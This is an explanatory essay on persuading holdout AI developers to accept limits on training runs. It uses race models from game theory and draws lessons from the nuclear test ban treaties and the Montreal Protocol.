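# Bargaining to bring holdout developers into limits on AI training runs

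## Why some developers refuse limits on training runs

A training-run limit is a rule that caps, delays or sets conditions on the training of large AI models. Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed such limits because they fear that the abilities of the most advanced models are outgrowing the methods for keeping them safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this fear using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while general AI research raises the level it has reached. When its capabilities are about to exceed the safe level, the developer has to hold them back, and a training-run limit is one way to make it do so.

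Limits on training runs face the same problem as arms control and environmental treaties. If a limit binds only some frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability), the others can keep training, take the lead and perhaps cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A holdout is a developer or state that declines to join an agreement whose success depends partly on it. What might get a holdout to join depends on why it refuses.

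### Training runs, compute and limits

A developer makes a model by means of a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text and other data, and after each batch they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve a little. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways of counting. One starts from the hardware:

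training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For language models it typically lies between 20 and 60 per cent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

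A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment, or about six in total.

Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say is usual for leading models. For regulation, they prefer calculating operations from hardware use, partly because a developer can report the result without disclosing its model's design or data.

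A compute cap forbids any run above a given number of FLOP. A delay forbids runs above some size until a set date, or limits how much the largest run can grow each year. A safety condition lets a run begin once the developer has met a standard, such as adequate security against model theft. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping all training, can use any of these. A compute threshold can also trigger duties without forbidding a run. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its most serious risks.

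Different kinds of limit affect developers differently, so a developer may refuse one and accept another. A cap restricts whoever is ahead and lets the others catch up. A delay tends to keep developers in their current order, so those behind have the most reason to object. A safety condition is easiest to meet for a company that already employs a large safety staff.

The training run is also becoming harder to define. Developers now get part of a model's ability from work after the main run, or from letting the model compute for longer when it answers a question. The Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model to a later stage that improved the model's reasoning. Algorithms also improve over time, so reaching the same capability takes less compute. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model is in use,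 but they warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to design models that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

### Three kinds of holdout

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes an ice hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the other players did. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective. The player added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them "and nobody would mind". A developer is in the same position if it would stop training if its rivals stopped, but continues because it fears being left behind. It needs assurance that its rivals will stop too. Such a developer gives up very little by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to show restraint that binds only if named others do the same.

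Other developers would do best by free riding, which means continuing to train while everyone else stops. Free riders aren't acting out of fear, so a rival's promise to stop doesn't reassure them and only leaves them with less competition.

Some developers refuse because they think the risk is overstated or the limit is harmful. In September 2026, after several American developers had proposed to slow down together, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that the United States should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. An offer to stop if he stops would not persuade someone who holds that view.

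Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a post that customers will not use AI agents that disregard their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment (the work of making models behave as people intend) will lose customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that Meta had held back its own Muse agent over safety and security concerns without first asking rivals to do the same. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he also pointed to the liability companies face if their models cause harm. If these incentives work, an industry-wide limit adds little safety and delays whatever good the new models would do.

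The limit could even make things worse by binding the careful companies that sign it while those that do not sign move ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. And a limit set in FLOP restricts the amount of computation, which is only loosely related to a model's capability and even more loosely to its danger.

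The argument from markets is the weakest of these objections. Customers will drop an agent that fails them, but they have much less reason to drop one that serves them well and endangers strangers. Liability deters only the harms that a court can trace and a company could afford to pay for. The other objections are stronger because even someone who takes the risk very seriously may believe that a compute cap is the wrong instrument, or that it would hand the lead to reckless developers. Sceptics also do not reject every kind of oversight. Observator News' *Meta şi Nvidia fac front comun şi resping apelurile de încetinire* reports that Zuckerberg called for a larger and more varied pool of outside evaluators, though he had said in August that no rule should delay American models by even a month. A developer like Meta may accept inspection more readily than delay.

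### An agreement among four developers

This example shows how much different offers affect these motives. Four developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing adds 3 to a developer's own payoff, but the added danger from each racer subtracts 2 from every developer's payoff, including the racer's.

| Number racing | Each racer gets | Each restrained developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
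| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | −5 | – |

A developer that switches from restraint to racing gains 3 and bears 2 of the extra cost, so it comes out 1 ahead whatever the others do. All four therefore race and end at −5, though they could all have had 0 by holding back. Schelling calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and he describes such situations by the size of the smallest group that gains from restraint even if no one else holds back. Here that size is two, because a pair that holds back while the other two race gets −4 each instead of −5.

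Without some further mechanism, cooperation stops at that pair. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews work by economists who study environmental treaties. They call an agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If one of the pair leaves, the other has no reason to hold back alone, so everyone races and the leaver's payoff drops from −4 to −5. Both members therefore stay. An outsider gets −1 now and would get −2 as a third member, so it stays out.

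A minimum-participation clause changes a developer's incentives by keeping an agreement from taking effect until enough parties, or specified parties, have joined. Suppose the clause requires all four developers to sign. If the other three sign, the fourth gets 0 by signing and −5 by refusing, because its refusal voids the agreement and everyone races. If any of the others refuses, the agreement fails whatever the fourth does, so signing is never worse than refusing.

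But the threat has to be believable. If one developer walks away, the remaining three would rather restrain themselves without it, at −2 each, than race at −5. They would therefore have good reason to rewrite the clause, and a holdout that foresees this can wait for them to do so.

Suppose the clause requires three signatories. If three developers sign, each will stay, because leaving would end the agreement and lower its payoff from −2 to −5. The fourth developer gets 1 outside and 0 inside, so it stays out, and every developer would like to be the fourth. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested both kinds of clause in economic experiments. They worked very well when the efficient outcome required everyone to participate. When it required only some of the players, participants often blocked coalitions that would have benefited their members,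 possibly because they resented those who would free-ride.

Some treaties still require only partial participation to take effect. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, show that states with an incentive to free ride may agree to a binding minimum number of members that leaves some of them outside. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* offers another explanation for some of these rules: full participation would be efficient, but a country with bargaining power can get a rule that lets it free ride.

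The three signatories could also pay the fourth to join. It gives up 1 by joining, so it needs a side payment (money, technology or access in return for joining) of more than 1. Its joining raises each of the others from −2 to 0, a combined gain of 6. If each contributes 0.5, the newcomer ends at 1.5 and the payers at −0.5, so all four are better off than before. But payment makes it even more attractive to be the last to join. A penalty on outsiders, like the trade restrictions threatened under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, also encourages joining but doesn't reward delay. Any penalty above 1 makes staying out the worse choice.

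So far, all four developers are free riders, since each would most like to race alone. Now suppose that most of the 3 is really the value of keeping up, so that a developer racing alone gains only 1 and ends at −1, below the 0 of joint restraint. Such a developer races because it fears being left behind, and once all four have stopped, none wants to start again. But racing also sustains itself, because a developer that holds back while three others race gets −6 instead of −5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among students of superintelligence, some of whom see a prisoner's dilemma between states while others see a trust dilemma. *Earth stewardship* makes the same distinction for climate policy, where the dilemma becomes a coordination problem if each country prefers to do its part provided that most others commit to doing theirs. The economist Scott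 Barrett thinks this distinction matters a great deal in practice, because the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

A sceptic changes the sums more than either of these. If the fourth developer believes that each racer costs only 0.5, it expects 2.5 from racing alone, so it needs more than 2.5 to join. A deal is still possible, because its membership is worth 6 to the others. But the clause requiring all four to join no longer gives it a reason to do so. It values a race among all four at 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets from joint restraint, so it is willing to let the agreement fail. The same is true of any developer that puts the cost per racer below 0.75.

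Evidence could therefore replace some of the payment needed to persuade a sceptic to join. A sceptic that came to accept the true cost of 2 would join for any payment above 1. Because sceptics must be paid more, a free rider has a reason to feign doubt, and it can be very hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

A developer may sign the agreement and then race in secret, for a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 it would get by complying. If detection brings a penalty of 3, cheating is worse than complying when the chance of detection exceeds one in three, because the expected penalty is then greater than 1. The sceptic believes it would gain 2.5 by racing in secret, so the chance of detection must exceed five in six to deter it. Verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) that is strong enough for one member may therefore be far too weak for another.

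### Races with a winner, and races that last

In the example, developers race only because most of the danger falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds impatience and competition for a prize as motives. The prize matters most if the first developer to build a very powerful system takes nearly everything. In that case, one developer outside the agreement can undo the restraint of all the others, and the total harm is no longer the sum of the harm each racer adds.

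Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case it is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

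Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

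or complete safety if μ is at least en. With four teams, full enmity and μ = 2, safety settles at one half, so the race is as likely as not to end in disaster. With two teams, or with enmity halved, the formula gives complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly suggest mergers and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by the winner to share its gains, which should help for a similar reason: a team with a claim on the winner's profits has less to lose by coming second.

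This race is slightly more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. For the same four teams, the formulas give a 60 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and about 61 per cent if each knows everyone's. A team with a long lead can be careful, but it cuts its precautions to stay in front if it sees a rival close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simplified. It assumes that all teams feel the same enmity and that each chooses its level of safety once, without being able to respond to the others. Later models relax the second assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and in each round a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that outsiders catch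 an unsafe developer, whose products then don't sell. This resembles the market discipline Zuckerberg relies on, but in the model buyers stay away only if the developer is caught.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. Players responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. An idealised game is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but the pattern suggests that developers who are behind are more likely to refuse limits.

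Fudenberg and Koh arrive at something similar by theory. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what is safe, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Starting level with each other and with safety, the two do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together once the effective hazard, a summary of that risk, reaches

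(1 − g)(α − β)

where α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Whether either firm then holds back is a further matter, because one could still gain by breaking away. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can pace themselves out of self-interest, with no government involved. In between, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, and the outcome turns on what each firm expects of the other. A single company could thus behave like a free rider at one estimate of the danger and, at a higher one, like the hockey player who only wants a rule.

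Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. An agreement may therefore have to offer the trailing firm a modernisation accommodation, a concession that lets a party keep improving its technology by permitted means or finish planned work.

Fudenberg and Koh argue against secrecy, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously and can respond when they see a rival stop holding back, while Armstrong's teams choose once and can use knowledge of each other only to judge how much risk to take. If a company's internal models stay hidden until release, it can break away and build a larger lead before its rival responds, and the longer that lag, the more tempting it is to break away.

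## How France and China came to sign the nuclear test ban

In 1963 France and China refused to join a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1996 both signed a treaty that banned underground tests as well. A test ban resembles a limit on training runs because it restricts how a party can improve a dangerous technology but lets the party keep what it has already built. France and China accepted the ban only after they had working arsenals and had each carried out a last round of tests.

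### The refusals of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty among themselves. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) counts 197 American, 103 Soviet and 21 British tests by 1958, and the three powers carried out about 200 more between September 1961 and the end of 1962. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960, and China did not test one until 1964.

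American weapons scientists argued that a rival could conceal underground explosions, so the three powers left these out of the ban and used underground tests to develop new weapons for decades. France and China would have lost more by joining, because their young programmes still relied on tests in the atmosphere. Time's *France* reported President Charles de Gaulle's jibe that many states had agreed because they lacked the means to test, and that asking them not to was like asking someone not to swim the Channel. According to Time's *Cold War*, Chinese broadcasts accused the Soviet leaders of a deal with Washington "to maintain a monopoly of nuclear weapons".

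The treaty took effect without France and China in October 1963, since it needed only the three negotiators' ratifications. More than a hundred other states joined. In the 1970s Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific. They argued that so many states had accepted the ban that it also applied to states that had not joined. France ended its atmospheric tests in 1974 and continued testing underground.

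### What had changed by 1996

By the 1990s both countries had much less to lose from a complete ban. France carried out 210 tests between 1960 and 1996, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *France*, and China carried out 45 between 1964 and 1996. Both had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so France and China would enter a test ban as members of that group. A ban could also hold back India and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT.

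The Cold War had also ended. According to the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026), the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in October 1991, and France, the United States and Britain followed a year later. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the treaty permanent as part of a package that called for a comprehensive test ban no later than 1996. That left France and China about a year to finish any tests they still wanted.

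### Last tests

Four days after that decision, China exploded a bomb with the force of roughly 85,000 to 110,000 tons of TNT. On 13 June 1995 Jacques Chirac, the new French president, announced up to eight tests between September 1995 and May 1996. He promised that they would be France's last and that France would sign the ban if negotiators completed it in 1996. The tests were to prepare French laboratories to maintain the arsenal without further explosions. In effect, France allowed itself a round of modernisation before joining the ban, without asking anyone's permission. The other nuclear powers and its European allies made little comment.

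The public reaction was much stronger. Protesters disrupted French embassies and companies around the world, and shoppers from Australia to Germany boycotted French goods, especially wine. France stopped in January 1996 after six tests and pledged to dismantle its Pacific test sites.

The anger also helped make the treaty stricter. The nuclear powers had been discussing exemptions for small explosions. France and Britain wanted to allow occasional safety tests, while the United States favoured a private agreement among the five powers permitting yields of up to four pounds of TNT, according to the Acronym Institute. By mid-1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a limit of 500 tons. After the Chinese test and Chirac's announcement, states without nuclear weapons would no longer accept any exemption for small explosions.

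On 10 August France agreed to ban "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and President Bill Clinton committed the United States to the same wording the next day. French diplomats have claimed credit for the breakthrough. Johnson, who had campaigned for a test ban herself, gives more of the credit to the protesters and to the independent scientists who exposed the private talks on exemptions.

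China continued testing until 29 July 1996, when it exploded its forty-fifth bomb, and declared a moratorium from the next day. Two months earlier, according to a record of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, Austria had described China as the only country still planning tests and appealed to it to stop. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, had said that China would stop once the treaty took effect. The treaty has still not taken effect, so under that condition China could still be testing today.

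### Substitutes for testing

A total ban was easier for the nuclear powers to accept because they could maintain their weapons without testing. In 1994 the United States set up a stockpile stewardship programme, partly to persuade its weapons laboratories to move away from testing. Scientists in the programme use laboratory experiments and computer models to judge whether ageing warheads remain safe and reliable. In August 1995 the JASON group, a panel of scientific advisers to the government, concluded that test explosions below 1,000 tons would contribute only marginally to the safety of the stockpile.

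Clinton attached six conditions to the ban to reassure the laboratories, the Pentagon and Congress. He promised a well-funded stewardship programme, modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and continued work on monitoring and intelligence. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his advisers could no longer vouch for a weapon critical to deterrence. President Kennedy had made similar promises to win support for the 1963 treaty, and Russia announced a nearly identical list in May 1996. The stewardship funding helped divide the opposition by giving some laboratory scientists an interest in the new programme, though others still wanted to test.

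Critics saw the substitutes as a loophole. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical tests, experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The announcement weakened confidence that the treaty would prevent new weapon designs. Miguel Marín Bosch, a Mexican diplomat who had chaired the test-ban talks, complained that technologically advanced states give up a weapons activity once they can do without it, and then ban it for everyone else.

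China was behind in some of this technology. The Acronym Institute reports that China feared it could not carry out the very small tests that the Americans and British favoured. Exempting such tests would therefore have widened the gap between China and its rivals, while a ban on explosions of every size barred all of them from these tests.

### China's bargaining

China's most unusual demand was an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried them for mining and construction, with little success. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. Almost every other delegation objected, because a nuclear device built for excavation is essentially the same as a bomb.

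In February 1996 Iran proposed that the treaty's members could approve a peaceful nuclear explosion by a four-fifths vote. Several delegations liked the idea because they expected no request to succeed. Campaigners then pointed out that laboratories could pass off weapons research as preparation for a request, and the proposal lost support. China next offered to accept the general ban if a separate article let members permit peaceful explosions by consensus. The Dutch chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, left this article out of his draft treaty in May. On 6 June China said it could accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions, and on 18 June it proposed that the treaty's review conferences should consider lifting it.

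Canada had told the Conference on Disarmament that it disagreed with the concept of peaceful nuclear explosions, but it worked with China on a compromise. The treaty bans these explosions. A review conference, which members may hold every ten years, considers whether to allow them only if a member requests it. If the conference agrees by consensus, it can recommend an amendment that allows them but rules out any military benefit. A separate amendment conference must then also adopt the amendment by consensus, so a single state can block the change at either stage. China therefore gave up the exemption in practice but could still say that peaceful explosions might be allowed later.

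Sha conceded much less over on-site inspections. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists the possible abuse of these inspections as one of two issues on which China stood firm in the later stages. Under the treaty, an Executive Council of 51 states decides whether inspectors may visit the site of a suspicious event. The United States wanted quick inspections that could be based on any evidence, including its own intelligence. China feared espionage and wanted each inspection to require 34 votes, two-thirds of the Council.

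Ramaker proposed a simple majority, which is 26 if every member votes. Sha said China could not sign on those terms, but he lowered his demand to three-fifths after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The Americans had warned the Conference on Disarmament that reopening the text would probably doom the treaty, but in August they reopened it and agreed to a minimum of 30 votes. The United States won the right to support a request with data from its own satellites and sensors, though not from spying. These terms let each side tell sceptics at home that it had protected what mattered most to them.

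### Monitoring

The treaty's monitoring network uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations record the shock an explosion sends through the ground, underwater stations record its sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up low-frequency pressure waves in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which help show whether an explosion was nuclear. A data centre in Vienna processes the results.

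North Korea's small underground test in 2006 was an early trial for the network. In a comment printed in Johnson's book, Tibor Tóth, then head of the treaty organisation, wrote that 20 stations detected the test even though the network was only 60 per cent complete. Robert Floyd, the organisation's current head, says the network can detect even a relatively small weapon test anywhere in the world, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

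The network is less certain to detect the smallest explosions, and a state might muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The US State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. On-site inspections could settle some of these doubts, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

### A veto for 44 states

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it. Ramaker drew up the list from participating members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, Britain and China wanted the list to cover India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. Many other delegations preferred to require only a set number of ratifications, or to let a conference waive the requirement if one country held out, but Russia, Britain and China would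 not accept a waiver.

India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within ten years. Without that commitment, it argued, a ban would preserve their advantage by freezing arsenals at different levels. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India could not accept any restraint on its capability while others refused to give up their weapons. Ramaker's draft at that point required ratification by every state hosting certain monitoring facilities, in an attempt to tie India to the treaty. The requirement made India less cooperative, and on 26 June it withdrew its stations from the network.

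British officials apparently believed that India would hate to be the only country outside the treaty. George Perkovich, an American analyst of nuclear politics in South Asia, warned in early June that it made no sense to depend on India's ratification if India was unlikely to sign. Clinton persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to soften his government's position, but too late to change the text. In August India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, and in 1998 both India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

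The test ban's entry-into-force clause lets any one of 44 countries keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone. The risk of the treaty failing puts no pressure on a country that would rather have no treaty, just as it would put none on a sceptical developer who is content to let an agreement fail. The NPT's requirement was much easier to meet, since it needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, and France and China joined 22 years later. Johnson argues that it would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities.

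### The treaty in 2026

Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the comprehensive ban to 179 parties, but nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Of the two 1963 holdouts, only France has ratified the treaty, which it did in 1998.

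Yet states have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, six of them by North Korea, compared with more than 2,000 before. Most governments have followed the treaty even though it is not yet legally in force. Much of this restraint now depends on whether rivals test, so it could end if a single important state resumed testing.

In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said the tests would not involve underground nuclear explosions, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Floyd has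 urged China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, so that none would have to go first.

### Buying votes for New START

A government that wants to join a treaty may also face holdouts at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. In 2010 President Barack Obama asked the Senate to approve New START, which would limit the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican who had led the Senate's defeat of the comprehensive test ban in 1999, pressed Obama to spend more on nuclear weapons and the laboratories that maintain them.

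Obama had already proposed spending $80 billion over ten years on the weapons complex. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, given the unresolved questions about modernisation. A Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". The commitment grew to about $85 billion, and FAS's *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* notes that the administration also promised well over $100 billion for missiles and bombers.

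On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Kyl had won the money, but he and 25 other Republicans voted against the treaty (The Washington Times, 2010). Other senators were more responsive. Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran had signed a letter to Obama about modernisation funding, and he replied on 20 December with a description of his spending plans (Congressional Record, 2010). Both voted yes, as did 11 other Republicans. Without those 13 votes the treaty would have failed.

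The money probably helped, though it was not the only inducement. Obama had also written a letter supporting missile defence, and the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads. The exchange was also uneven because the Senate gave its approval once, whereas Congress would have to vote on the promised money every year. One senator argued in the Congressional Record (2010) that the latest budget projection was only a start on the modernisation and could not be an accurate forecast of what it would need.

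### From test bans to training limits

China disputed how easily inspectors could enter its territory under the test ban, even though most of the monitoring would be done by distant sensors, which can record the waves from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. A training run sends out no such waves, so parties to a limit on training would need closer access to one another's facilities from the start.

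The substitutes for nuclear testing are even harder to carry over to AI. Laboratory work and simulation were mainly meant to keep existing weapons reliable. A comparable concession to AI developers would let them run, repair and study the models they already have. But developers also want better algorithms and more efficient training, which would let them build more capable models within the same compute cap. A concession that covered this research could defeat the purpose of the limit.

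Letting developers finish planned work carries a similar danger. Six more French explosions did little to change the balance of power because France already had a working arsenal, but one last large training run could produce a model well beyond its developer's previous ones, possibly the one the limit was meant to prevent. A developer might also start new projects to have something to finish before the deadline.

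The biggest difference is that France and China could stop testing in 1996 and keep both their weapons and their status as nuclear powers. A developer behind the frontier would have to stop before it had a model comparable to the leaders', so its position is closer to that of France and China in 1963. It also resembles that of India in 1996. India had carried out one nuclear explosion, in 1974, and objected that the ban would lock in the lead of others. Negotiators offered it references to disarmament in the preamble and assurances that the treaty did not oblige it to sign, but India did not join.

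## How the Montreal Protocol drew in China, India and the chemical companies

India joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, four years before it turned down the test ban. China had joined a year before India. Both had refused at first but changed their minds after richer countries agreed to pay the costs, and they faced trade bans if they stayed out. By then DuPont, an American company and the world's largest maker of the chemicals, also wanted to phase them out.

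### The 1987 agreement and its opponents

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap and non-toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and because it acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

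The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) covers five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and each chemical is weighted by the damage it does, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11.

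Developing countries objected that they had not caused ozone depletion. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but accounted for 88 per cent of CFC use. China and India used very little, but they had 35 per cent of the world's population and fast-growing demand. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four.

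The Chinese and Indian governments both accepted that ozone loss was a problem. A spokesman for China's environment agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals anyway. India also feared having to buy patented substitutes from Western companies, and two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find, let alone regulate.

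### DuPont's change of position

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs and more than half of US capacity. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, while lobbying against any limits until the science was settled. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what happened next, partly from interviews with company officials.

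American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in 1975, and the US government then banned most of them. European governments did not, and European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban and were left with idle factories. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, barely moved for more than a decade. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained on sale.

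The discovery of the ozone hole revived the political pressure. In 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. The company's environmental manager also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. That September DuPont endorsed international limits on CFC production.

By then DuPont could profit from a limit. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few rivals could make them. Customers could absorb the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Only a government limit could create this market. It had to be international to keep European producers from taking DuPont's customers again. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on American officials assuring it that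 the terms would give the Europeans no advantage.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that DuPont had made the real decision in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that management had been consistent throughout, so a change of leadership does not explain the shift. By 1988 the science, the threat of regulation and the prospect of profit all favoured stopping production, so DuPont's behaviour can't show which of them would have been enough alone.

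DuPont's plan only partly worked. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its replacement, Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, and American law soon limited some of the substitutes because they also harmed the ozone layer.

### The threshold for taking effect

The protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It met both conditions on time.

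Like other minimum-participation clauses, this one meant that early signatories did not have to cut consumption alone. The consumption test also prevented a group of small users from bringing into force a treaty that would achieve little. Unlike the test ban treaty, the protocol did not require any particular country to ratify it. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could have kept it from taking effect, but China and India consumed too little to do so. Because the protocol could take effect without them, the threshold gave them no incentive to join.

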